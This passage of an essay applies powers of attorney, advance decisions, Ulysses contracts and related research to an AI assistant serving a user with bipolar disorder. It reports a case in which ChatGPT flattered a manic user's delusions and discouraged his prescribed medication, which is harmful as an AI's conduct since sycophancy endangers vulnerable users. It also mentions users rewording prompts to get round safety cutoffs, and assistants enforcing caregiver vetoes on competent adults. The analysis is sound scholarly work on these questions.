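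Tom's instructions to an AI assistant would concern both property and personal welfare. A limit on purchases concerns property, so by analogy it could apply while Nadia is well. An instruction to stop discussing business plans, or to urge her to sleep, is closer to personal welfare, and an English attorney could not make that kind of decision for her while she could make it herself. An appointment could follow the same pattern by applying Tom's spending limit all year and his instructions about conversation only after a finding that she is ill.

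Whether Nadia can remove Tom also depends on her capacity. An English donor can revoke a lasting power of attorney at any time while she has the capacity to revoke it. If Nadia has that capacity at 3 a.m., she can remove Tom without waiting three days; otherwise he stays. Under OpenAI's chain of command, her new message replaces her old one whether or not she has capacity.

The Uniform Act also guards against accidental revocation. A new power of attorney does not cancel an earlier one merely because the two conflict, so the grantor has to state that she is revoking the earlier one. An assistant that followed this rule would keep Tom's limit when Nadia asked for an expensive purchase, and would consider dropping it only if she asked to remove Tom.

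American agents have another advantage over Tom. Because banks and others often refused to deal with agents, the Uniform Act can make them liable for rejecting a properly witnessed power without an accepted reason. In return, they do not have to investigate the agent, and they can rely on the power in good faith if they do not know the grantor has revoked it. OpenAI's published ranking puts no such pressure on a model to accept Tom's word.

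### The nominated person

In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 gives a further role to a patient's *nearest relative*, who can object to some detentions in hospital and seek the patient's discharge but does not choose her treatment. Officials identify the nearest relative from a fixed list, on which a parent normally comes before a brother. The Mental Health Act 2025 will replace the nearest relative with a *nominated person* (Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson, *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes*, 2026). The patient will choose that person, according to Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025*, so Nadia could pick Tom over her parents.

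She can't do so yet. The first parts of the Act to take effect were some formal sections and, on 18 February 2026, others mostly about prisoners and patients who leave hospital under conditions (Mental Health Law Online, *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*). Two more sections, on private care providers and the notification of incidents, followed on 6 April (Mental Health Law Online, *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the rest. The law firm Hempsons thought most other changes were unlikely for about two years, and Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025* puts the first major phase in 2027. Full implementation may take ten years, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

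A nominated person mainly helps the patient resist what professionals want to do to her, whereas Tom would use his power over the assistant to restrict what Nadia can do.

### Two standards for Tom's decisions

The standard for an attorney's decisions can be *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the person would have decided, or *best interests*, which means deciding by what is best for her, all things considered. The Uniform Act puts the grantor's known expectations first and her best interest second, because its drafters believed substituted judgment better protects her self-determination.

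An English attorney must always act in the donor's best interests, but this standard gives her wishes more weight than its name suggests. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for the public, lists her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values as things to consider, along with the views of people close to her. Even if Nadia lacked capacity, her attorney would therefore need to consider her 3 a.m. plea, but would not be bound by it.

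The two standards could lead Tom to different instructions. Suppose the £40,000 is a deposit on a flat in the street where he and Nadia grew up. For years, while well, she has told him she would empty her savings to live there. A doctor has confirmed that she cannot make the decision tonight, and the seller will not wait. Under substituted judgment, Tom should probably raise the limit, because she would have paid. Under best interests, he might refuse, because losing all her savings just as an episode threatens her job could hurt her more than losing the flat. An English attorney would have to take her long-held wish seriously but could still turn the purchase down.

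Best interests is not always the stricter standard. If Nadia had not slept for two nights and a private nurse for the weekend cost £900, Tom might think the nurse was worth the money. But if she has always refused to pay for that kind of help, then under substituted judgment, he should keep the limit where it is.

The two standards can also differ on how the assistant should respond in conversation. Perhaps Nadia writes songs when her mood is high and has said, while well, that the songs are worth some lost sleep. Under substituted judgment the assistant could help her with a lyric at 4 a.m., but under best interests it would probably encourage her to go to bed.

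The disagreement mostly disappears where Nadia has written down what she wants and why. Tom then has to guess only about what her terms don't cover. The American drafters similarly recommend that a grantor record any expectation an outsider might think is bad for her.

### How well surrogates guess

Substituted judgment requires the surrogate, the person who decides for a patient, to know what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which researchers described hypothetical illnesses, asked patients which treatments they would want, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed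 the patient's wishes.

Surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than guessing, but not by much. On a question with two possible answers, random guesses would be right half the time, so surrogates close 36% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. A stranger could do as well on some questions by predicting what most people want. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, always predicting refusal would be right 70% of the time. The same three researchers reported in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that predictions based on what most people want could match the accuracy of surrogates.

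These results weaken one argument for obeying Tom, that Nadia's choice of him shows he knows her mind, but they do not show that she was wrong to choose him. Accuracy scores count all errors equally, but a patient may fear unwanted treatment far more than missing a treatment she would have accepted. Accuracy is also measured against her answer about an imagined illness, which might change if she became ill. And some people care more about who decides than about what they decide. A woman may want her husband to decide, even knowing that he could get it wrong, because he will have to live with the decision.

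Tom's task also differs from a deathbed surrogate's because Nadia's episodes end, so he can ask her afterwards whether he set the limit where she would have wanted it. The studies did not test surrogates who had this kind of repeated feedback, which seems likely to help.

### A prediction instead of a person

If surrogates are poor at guessing what patients want, an algorithm might be more accurate. Some bioethicists have proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would infer a patient's wishes from the known preferences of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics have objected that even a usually correct prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would be based on other people's choices and ignore her own reasons.

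Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, accept much of this criticism and propose instead a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate for her and would reflect her values more directly. They also hope it could relieve surrogates who agonise over making the decision alone.

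A predictor of this kind would be a serious alternative to Tom. It would be available at 3 a.m. and would not stand to inherit Nadia's savings. An assistant that had talked to her every day for years might also have information about her that her brother does not.

One difficulty is that the model may learn from messages Nadia sent during earlier episodes. It could then learn that she often wants to spend £40,000 at night and correctly predict that she wants to now. Training it only on messages from periods when she was well would help, but someone would have to decide which periods those were. Nadia could mark them herself once an episode was over.

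A more basic objection is that someone can predict Nadia's choices very well, as her accountant may, without having any authority to make them. OpenAI's rule against acting on a guess about a user's later choice reflects the same concern. A defender could reply that Nadia might authorise the predictor in advance, as she authorised Tom. That would answer the objection about consent but leave nobody to hold responsible. A court can order an agent to repay what he lost, and Nadia can ask Tom to explain his decision. Tom can also phone her and change his mind when he hears her voice.

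The tool would be more useful as Tom's adviser. It could show him what Nadia wrote about the flat in the spring, including the passages that support its prediction, and let him give the instruction. But if he is sleepy, Tom may approve whatever the tool suggests. The tool would also show him private writing that Nadia may never have meant him to see, so she should agree in advance to what it can quote.

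### Assistants that answer to a caregiver

Some older people already use AI systems that let another person take part in decisions. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability beyond normal ageing. They interviewed 31 of them and learned about the other 14 from family members and doctors. The participants used health apps, medical question-answering assistants, memory training programs and chatbots for companionship.

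One of them, a 60-year-old man with mild impairment, tried to change the time of a reminder. He thought he could just press the button, but the system required family confirmation through "a second person's face recognition", which in effect let a relative veto the change. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a welfare attorney could not have overruled him on this unless he lacked capacity for that decision or the attorney reasonably believed that he did. From his account, the confirmation requirement does not seem to have depended on any such finding.

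Users with mild impairment often resented controls of this kind. A 67-year-old man complained that a system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself, adding, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 66-year-old woman said the features meant to make the systems accessible had become barriers because they forced her to involve other people in tasks she could do alone. Caregivers and doctors valued the same controls for reducing risk and making somebody accountable.

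People with more severe impairment seemed to object less, but this is weak evidence that they were content. Caregivers described all 11 participants with severe impairment, none of whom gave their own account. Meng and colleagues warn that such people may have become less able to notice or express a problem, or may have lowered their expectations. One man with moderate impairment, speaking for himself, said that the limits would once have made him angry but suited him now that he could feel his mind slowing down.

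A better design would match the level of control to the stakes. In *AI-Care*, Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias that divides its records this way. The patient can change her calendar and to-do list by talking to the assistant. She can look up her medication and allergy records but can't change them, because a caregiver controls them. Caregivers can also review a log of the assistant's changes.

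Four women with mild to moderate dementia tried the prototype and liked it, rating it 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. Their tasks were to add a to-do item, add a calendar entry and check an allergy list. None of these brought them into conflict with their caregivers, so the ratings don't show how they would feel about being overruled.

In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whom an AI agent should work for when an older person and a caregiver might want different things from it. They drew 25 storyboards of such situations. In one, the agent goes with a woman to an appointment and her son later asks it what happened. The participants were 18 healthy older adults, 10 people in early cognitive decline, and the caregivers of those 10. They expected the agent to work for the older person at first and to shift gradually towards the caregiver as the decline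 progressed.

This sounds like a durable power of attorney that takes effect gradually, and the healthy participants did want the agent to decide as they would, which is substituted judgment. But those in decline preferred it to decide as their caregivers would, partly because they worried about being a burden. If a mother sincerely wants her daughter's judgment to replace her own, following the daughter also respects the mother's wishes. But a person who feels like a burden may give up more control than she wants to, and may find it hard to say so in a study that includes her caregiver.

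People in early decline can also want the opposite kind of help. For *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 healthy older adults and 9 pairs of an older adult with memory problems and a caregiver. Some of those in decline suggested that an agent who knew them well could speak up for them when they no longer could. An agent that now served the caregiver instead would be badly placed to do that. Participants were reacting to drawings of imagined products, so their answers show what they hope for but not how they would feel after using one for a year.

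"The caregiver" is also not always one obvious person. Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, interviewed ten pairs of older adults and caregivers three times each. Half of the caregivers were friends or neighbours, and only one was an adult child. The older adults gave different tasks to different people and hid from their children how much help they were getting. An assistant that reported to the nearest adult child by default would expose what they wanted to keep private. To avoid that, it would need to know whom the user had appointed and for what.

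Five of the ten caregivers also said that they sometimes experienced cognitive decline themselves. Under both the American and English statutes, an attorney's appointment ends if he loses capacity, and the grantor can name a replacement in advance. A delegate's appointment needs the same provisions, and someone other than the delegate has to be able to notice if the delegate loses capacity.

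## Advance directives: instructions written for a later condition

Tom may be asleep when his sister's message arrives, and even awake he may misjudge what she would want. An *advance directive* reduces both problems. It is a statement a person makes while she can decide for herself, telling others how to treat her later, when she may not be able to. The familiar examples concern unconscious or dying patients, who cannot contradict what they wrote, whereas Nadia contradicts her own instructions at 3 a.m.

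### When a written refusal binds

English law makes one kind of directive binding, which the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* calls an advance decision. An adult with capacity refuses a specified treatment in case she later lacks the capacity to consent to it. She can use ordinary words, and she needs to put the decision in writing only if the treatment would keep her alive. A valid and applicable decision has the same effect as a refusal made with full capacity when the treatment is proposed.

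The decision stops being valid if she withdraws it while she has capacity, which she can do aloud. It also stops being valid if she later makes a lasting power of attorney that lets someone else consent to or refuse the same treatment, or if she does anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision.

The decision does not apply if she still has capacity, if doctors propose a different treatment, or if the circumstances she specified are absent. It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has changed that she did not foresee and that would have affected her decision. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must say in writing that the refusal holds even if her life is at risk, and sign it in front of a witness, who also signs.

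For anyone who wants both a document and a delegate, the rule about attorneys makes the order important. If Nadia refuses a drug in writing and then gives Tom the power to decide about that drug, Tom's decision replaces hers. If she appoints him first and writes the refusal afterwards, the refusal stands. The designer of an AI assistant would also have to decide whether a user's written instructions or her delegate prevails, and Nadia ought to know the answer before she names anyone.

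A hospital that ignores a binding refusal may have to pay compensation. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026), a lawyer's guide to these sections, mentions Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed artificially for 22 months against her advance decision. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000. But the Act protects doctors who treat a patient if they are not satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists. It also protects doctors who withhold treatment because they reasonably believe one exists. While a court is deciding, doctors may keep the patient alive and prevent a serious deterioration.

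An expiry date can end a directive just when the person needs it. XB, a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes, wanted doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer make his needs known. His carers recorded this on a form from the internet that had a box marked "valid until", and someone filled it in. Investigating how he had given his consent took over a month, and the case reached court days before the expiry date. The judge upheld the decision after finding that a professional had entered the date without discussing it with him. A timer like the one OpenAI requires for an assistant's long tasks could cause the same problem for Nadia, because her terms could run out mid-episode, when she is in no state to renew them.

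### Refusals and requests

Nobody can use an advance decision to demand treatment. A patient who can still make her own decisions cannot insist on an operation that her doctors consider futile, and writing the demand down beforehand does not change that. Ruck Keene explains that such a request still counts as evidence of her wishes when others decide in her best interests, and that it carries more weight in writing. The charity Mind's page on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* calls the broader kind of document an advance statement, which can cover almost anything and does not bind anyone.

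Under the Mental Health Act, doctors can give some treatments for mental disorder even when the patient has validly refused them in advance, though they should give the refusal great weight. A patient can block electroconvulsive therapy in advance, except in an emergency where it is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent a serious deterioration. In Germany, by contrast, professionals must honour a specific refusal in a valid directive even when doing so is against the patient's medical interest, according to *The Content of Psychiatric Advance Directives*.

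Most of Nadia's instructions are requests to warn Tom and discourage new business plans. Her spending limit looks more like a refusal, but it differs from a medical one. An advance decision stops a doctor from giving a particular treatment to a patient who cannot consent, whereas Nadia wants her assistant to withhold help that she will be asking for. The nearest medical case is a patient who refused a treatment in writing and now asks for it.

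### When the patient later says the opposite

Lawyers have read the words "clearly inconsistent" in two ways. On a narrow reading, only what the patient did before she lost capacity can count as inconsistent. This rule is clear, but Ruck Keene points out that it could oblige a medical team to withhold treatment from someone who is pleading for it.

In *Re PW* (2021), Mr Justice Poole took the wider view that a patient's words or actions can undo an advance decision even after the patient has lost capacity. He said that a court should not strain to find an inconsistency, and that a merely arguable one is not enough. But the decision must remain the patient's *fixed* decision, so wavering may undo it. Five years earlier, in *Re QQ*, Mr Justice Keehan thought a woman's occasional, fleeting statements that she would accept medication would not have invalidated her refusal. This was an aside,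 because he had already found that she lacked capacity when she wrote the refusal.

A patient cannot exclude this rule in the document itself. *A Local Authority v E* (2012) concerned a woman with severe anorexia whose document included an instruction not to treat contrary behaviour as a change of decision. The judge indicated that he would have held that instruction invalid, and Ruck Keene concludes that no advance decision can contain a binding order to ignore what the patient later does. A court would probably strike out the instruction and keep the rest. Nadia's 72-hour clause is such an order, so it would not bind a doctor in an English advance decision, though her other terms might survive. One message at 3 a.m. is more like QQ's passing remarks than a settled reversal, but the resemblance would weaken if she repeated it every day for a fortnight.

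E's case also shows the value of evidence from the day of writing. The judge declined to uphold her refusal because he doubted that she had capacity when she signed it. Ruck Keene therefore advises people to have their capacity confirmed at the time if others may later question it, though he admits that many resent the idea. Nadia could get a short note from her doctor in the spring with little effort, but it would be hard to obtain one afterwards.

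A doctor could also argue that a patient's advance refusal does not apply because she never anticipated how differently she would feel once ill. This argument is easy to abuse. Ruck Keene thinks it comes "perilously close to replacing [the patient's] autonomy with paternalism". Applied to Nadia, it would cancel her terms whenever she disliked them, even though she wrote them because she expected to dislike them.

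### Dworkin's argument for the earlier self

*Precedent autonomy* is the claim that a person's earlier competent wishes can govern her later treatment. It is the best-known reason for giving weight to an advance directive even when the person who wrote it now wants something else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the claim in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo.

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, visited Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, and described her in a medical journal. She read mysteries but skipped around at random, painted the same picture over and over, and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's,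 and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He argues for following the document.

1. People have *experiential interests*, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Good food and a walk in the woods serve these interests, and they matter only because of how they feel.
2. People also have *critical interests*, in what they believe makes a life good as a whole, such as being close to their children or doing worthwhile work. Someone can be wrong about these, and can fail in them without feeling any worse.
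3. Autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions about what is important. It can't matter only because people know what is good for them, since we also respect choices that the chooser admits are bad for her.
4. Shaping a life in this way requires some grasp of the life as a whole. Margo has lost that, so her present wishes no longer have the authority that autonomy gives.
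5. Her signed refusal did have that authority, since she made it with her convictions intact and about this very condition. Losing the capacity to make a new decision does not cancel an old one.
6. Her critical interests also survive her loss of interest in them, because a bad last chapter can spoil a life even if the person living through it is content. So concern for her good points the same way as respect for her autonomy.

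Dworkin concludes that treating Margo's pneumonia would violate her autonomy, however cheerful she is. He leaves open whether a doctor should treat her anyway. People may find it unforgivable to let someone die who so plainly enjoys living, and he accepts that there may be other good reasons to treat her. But he argues that anyone who treats her cannot claim to be respecting her choice.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. If Margo can still exercise some autonomy, her present choices compete with the directive. The sixth premise is also contestable, since it requires carers to promote a good that Margo no longer recognises.

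### Three lines of attack

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people live by a plan their whole lives. Many take things as they come, and a policy based on what careful planners want would suit them badly. She also thinks people who write directives about dementia know too little about it. They picture misery and humiliation, and may not imagine a life like Margo's. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation today and can ask questions and change her mind tomorrow, Margo will never be able to reconsider.

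Dresser's most serious complaint is that letting Margo die would harm her now, by taking away a life she enjoys for the sake of interests she has stopped caring about. Dworkin can answer that people often have interests they are unaware of, as a man does in his wife's fidelity. This shows that Margo's critical interests may still exist, but not that they should outweigh everything she now feels.

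Agnieszka Jaworska disputes the fourth premise. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she accepts that values deserve more respect than passing desires, but denies that having values requires a view of one's whole life. She holds that to value something is to think it worth wanting, to recognise that one could be mistaken about it, and to tie some of one's self-respect to it. Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still do this. One of her examples is Dr B, a patient who took part in a psychologist's research. He regarded the research as serious scientific work and the day centre's games as mere filler. He could not have organised the research himself, but he could say why it mattered. Jaworska concludes that carers should help such patients live by the values they still have. Her argument leaves Margo's case open, because Firlik's account does not establish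 whether Margo valued her painting or simply liked it.

The third objection is that the person who signed the directive and the later patient are not the same person. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, which can be stronger or weaker. If dementia has cut most of these links, the woman who signed the refusal may have had no more authority over Margo than a stranger would.

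Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock answer this in *Deciding for Others* (1989) by asking how much continuity a person needs to remain the same person. If the threshold is low, most patients with dementia pass it and their directives keep their authority. A high threshold would also disrupt contracts, promises and punishments, which all assume that people remain the same through large psychological changes. A patient who falls below even a low threshold has probably lost so much that no person remains, so her directive does not impose one person's wishes on another. It works more like a will, disposing of what its author left behind. Buchanan and Brock still limit what a directive may do to a patient who can feel pain. They also give it somewhat less authority than a competent refusal made at the time of treatment, since medicine may have advanced and nobody can question the author about her reasons.

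Their reply works best in extreme cases. Margo's is somewhere in the middle. She has lost much of her character, but much of the person remains, so in her case the reply depends mostly on the low threshold.

One of Parfit's own cases, however, suggests that distance between earlier and later selves does not automatically favour the later one. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her his delegate by having her promise never to consent, even if he asks. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it.

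### Which objections reach Nadia

Philosophers built these arguments around irreversible decline, but Nadia's episodes last for weeks and she recovers. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also considered a case closer to hers, in which a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions becomes deranged and asks for one. Dworkin thought that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy if he would later recover his reason and be appalled that he had received it.

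The identity objection hardly applies to Nadia, who at 3 a.m. still remembers her brother, her bank balance and the terms she wrote. Even if mania did turn her into someone else, that person would have no right to spend Nadia's savings. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites a comparison of studies in three European countries in which people with a stake in psychiatric directives had few or no worries that past and present selves might be different people.

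Dresser's point about ignorance is also weaker here, because Nadia has been manic before and knows how it harms her. She can revise her terms after every episode, which Margo cannot do. The objection still applies in full to a user who has never been ill and writes strict terms after reading an alarming article.

Being overruled usually harms Nadia only a little. She may feel humiliated when her own assistant turns her down, and she may be furious for a few days, but afterwards she can say whether it was worth it. The case for overruling her is weaker when the loss is permanent, as when the assistant refuses to pay a deposit and she loses the flat.

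Only Jaworska's argument still applies, because mania does not remove the capacity to value. Nadia may sincerely think that living in her childhood street is worth all her savings, and be able to explain why. But both sets of values are hers, and her spring values will soon return, whereas Margo's earlier values may be gone for good. This supports protecting what Nadia could not get back, such as her savings, and letting the assistant help with anything she can undo later. It does not support terms that silence her for a month.

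The philosophy of dementia also doesn't help with the most likely problem, which is that Nadia may be well. If so, her message is an ordinary change of mind by a competent adult, and under Dworkin's theory her earlier words have no authority over it. Whether she has capacity at that moment is a separate question, and so is whether she can bind herself against a later refusal.

### What happened when patients wrote directives

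Psychiatric researchers have tested advance directives with people much more like Nadia than like Margo. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025) describes these as documents that record a patient's preferences about medication, the place of care, whom to contact and who should decide for her. A *joint crisis plan* is a version that the patient negotiates with her clinical team. Researchers have mostly studied whether such documents reduce compulsory hospital admission, and two large trials had different results.

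*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports CRIMSON, an English trial that randomly assigned patients of 64 community teams to make a joint crisis plan or receive usual care. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French study that gave patients a form and offered them help from a peer worker, someone who has been through mental illness and psychiatric care and is trained and employed to support others. The form covered early signs of relapse, ways of coping, and preferences about treatment and support. Just over a third of these patients had the type of bipolar disorder that includes full mania.

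| | Thornicroft and colleagues | Tinland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 569 | 394 |
| Psychiatric history required | An admission in the past two years | A compulsory admission in the past year |
| Who helped | The clinical team | A peer worker, if the patient wished |
| Compulsory admission, directive group | 49 people (18%) | 53 people (27.0%) |
| Compulsory admission, usual care | 56 people (20%) | 79 people (39.9%) |
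| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.39) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the directive. The English result is compatible with either a large benefit or some harm, so it does not show that the plans fail. In the French trial, roughly one fewer person was compulsorily admitted for every eight offered the intervention. Chance may explain part of the gap between the trials, since a rough comparison suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six.

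How staff carried out the English plans probably explains some of the rest. Thornicroft and colleagues found evidence that some sites had not fully implemented the plans, and that teams did the planning in routine review meetings where patients' preferences had little influence. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a review of the law and evidence in England and Wales, reports that clinicians held back because they felt ambivalent about care planning, believed they already shared decisions, or expected patients to ask for unrealistic things. The last worry seems exaggerated. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, the content of psychiatric directives is generally clear and compatible with professional standards.

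The French patients also had more to gain, because all of them had recently been in hospital against their will. They may have found it easier to be frank with peer workers, who had no power to detain anyone. But the patients and their psychiatrists knew who was in which group. A psychiatrist who knew that his patient had written a directive might have tried harder to persuade her to come in voluntarily, which would be a good outcome but not quite an effect of the document.

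Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of the five most robust trials, in which Molyneaux and colleagues found that advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%, a result between those of the two trials. The meta-analysis predates the French trial, which found a 32% reduction. Hospital admissions of all kinds change much less. In *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a systematic review, planning with a helper led to fewer admissions than the comparison in two controlled studies and made no significant difference in nine.

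Judging by the French figures, this may be because the directives changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. Similar proportions of both groups were admitted during the year, 35.7% with the intervention and 39.9% without it. All 79 of the usual-care patients who were admitted had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 admitted in the intervention group went in only voluntarily. For Nadia, a comparable success would be agreeing to ring her doctor during an episode, rather than going a year without mania.

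### How often anyone reads the document

Of the 196 people in the French intervention group, 107 completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and others followed it in 22 cases. Just over a quarter of those with a directive used it, which understates how often staff consulted directives in a crisis, because people who stayed well had no occasion to use theirs.

Writing the directive probably helped in itself, by getting patients to think about relapse with someone who had been through it. At the usual-care rate, about 78 people in the intervention group would have had a compulsory admission, but only 53 did. Even if compliance had prevented a compulsory admission in all of the 22 cases, it would not account for the whole difference of 25, although the true effect could be smaller. Intervention patients also scored higher on empowerment and recovery, but about a third of participants missed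 the final interview.

Telling people about directives is not enough to get most of them to write one. In the French trial, only 7% of usual-care patients completed a directive, though they received full information and were free to do so, compared with 55% of those who were also given the form and offered help. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, notes that people often write crisis plans once and then nobody uses them. Staff in the French trial learned that a directive existed only if the patient, a companion or an informed caregiver mentioned it.

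An AI assistant could easily remedy that last failure. If Nadia's terms are stored where the model always receives them, nobody has to find a paper form at 3 a.m. The other half of the French result would be harder to reproduce. A settings page that took her two minutes to complete would give her the document without the conversation, which may have produced much of the benefit.

### Digital advance statements for a chatbot

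Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in a 2025 preprint, *Delusions by design*. They examined news reports of 17 people who developed delusions during heavy chatbot use, often after starting with everyday tasks. They propose combining a personal set of instructions for the model with "reflective check-ins", digital advance statements and safeguards for escalation.

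Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, quotes some of the wording. The patient, ideally with a clinician, writes a "personalized instruction protocol" for the model to follow. It can list themes from her past delusions and early warning signs in her thinking, behaviour and mood. She also gives "permission for the AI to gently intervene if these patterns re-emerge." She can add an "anchoring message" to herself, which the chatbot shows her when she seems to be losing touch with reality.

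In her version, Nadia might write that in past episodes she became sure property prices were about to double, slept under four hours a night and stopped answering Tom's calls. If two of these signs recurred, the assistant would show her a paragraph she wrote in the spring. It could also suggest that she ring Tom, since the proposal allows for prompts to speak to a trusted person. Tom would have no standing under such a prompt and would hear about the episode only if she called him.

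A permission to intervene gently is also much weaker than Nadia's 72-hour clause. The assistant can show her the message and still do what she asks, so the statement rarely has to override her present request. It is therefore compatible with OpenAI's approved answer to the user who wanted a lava cake, and just as easy to ignore. It may suit early relapse, when she can still consider a doubt, better than the night of the £40,000.

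Personal triggers have a statistical advantage over the general monitoring that ChatGPT uses for suicide risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector for these signs again catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Across all users, only about 6% of its flags would be right. If the same detector monitored only Nadia, and she was manic for four weeks a year, about 88% of its flags would be right. But Nadia works late and talks excitedly about her songs, so she might set off many more false flags. Still, a user who discloses her illness gives the system information that a general detector lacks.

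The preprint's abstract says that the protocols "must be urgently trialled and co-designed with service users and clinicians". A revised version published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026 still called for urgent co-design, according to the reporter Rachel Sim. The proposal therefore relies on trials of paper directives and on clinical judgement.

Such a statement would have to counter the kind of exchange described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). It gave him some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but it also praised his "billion-pound brain" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. When he asked what mania was, it replied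 that mania usually brings a loss of insight, and treated his asking as a good sign. Nadia's assurance that she is well could mislead an assistant in the same way.

The hospital's care plan for him included the words "no ChatGPT". Staff imposed this while he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot, and it stayed in the plan with his consent after he went home. It then came close to an advance instruction, though a blunt one that relied on people around him and did not require the software to do anything. He recovered, but Shah and Morrin do not attribute this to the ban, because he had also stopped taking drugs, slept and received treatment. He had no psychiatric history, so he would have had no reason to write a directive before his first episode.

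*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) proposes offering directives to people like him. When any user starts discussing mental health or philosophical topics, the chatbot would invite her to describe what a crisis looks like for her and what helps, such as added reality-checking or a nudge to talk to someone she trusts. It would also ask who she is close to and how she usually sees people offline, so that it could later suggest those people by name. Pendse and colleagues call this a *prosocial* advance directive because it is also meant to guard against emotional dependence on the chatbot. Taking part would be optional, and inviting everyone might make the subject less shameful.

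Pendse and colleagues have a good argument for letting users write the rules. In interviews they review, people felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety mechanisms cut them off without a clear reason, and some reworded their prompts to get round the restriction. A user should find an interruption easier to accept if she asked for it and recognises the wording. The researchers also suggest storing a user's preferences about support in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. Directives stored there could take priority over her later messages, as long as she could not edit them from the chat.

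Pendse and colleagues' design would ask for a directive when a user first turns to a chatbot for support. They report that this often happens in moments of intense distress, so a weakness of the design is that a user might write her instructions while in the state they are meant to cover. Asking again a few weeks later, when she is calmer, would let her correct them. Pendse and colleagues have not tested the design with users, and they suggest measuring whether it increases people's sense of agency without discouraging them from seeking support.

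## Ulysses contracts: instructions meant to hold against a later refusal

Most advance statements for a chatbot would stop applying as soon as the user disagreed with them. Nadia wrote her 72-hour clause to apply even then, which makes it a *Ulysses contract*. A person makes one when she expects to want something that she now thinks she should not have, and arranges for other people to refuse her. The name comes from Ulysses, who expected to beg his sailors to untie him and told them to tie him tighter if he did.

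Unlike an ordinary advance directive, a Ulysses contract makes a difference only if its author later objects to what it prescribes. Researchers call the psychiatric version a self-binding directive. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, it differs from other psychiatric directives in that the patient agrees in advance to compulsory admission or treatment and cannot revoke the document in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

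Overspending is a common reason for wanting a Ulysses contract. Doctors can usually impose treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, but social and financial damage often comes earlier (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). A patient could use the contract to request admission at that earlier stage, for example when her partner or a friend notices the warning signs.

### How the idea developed

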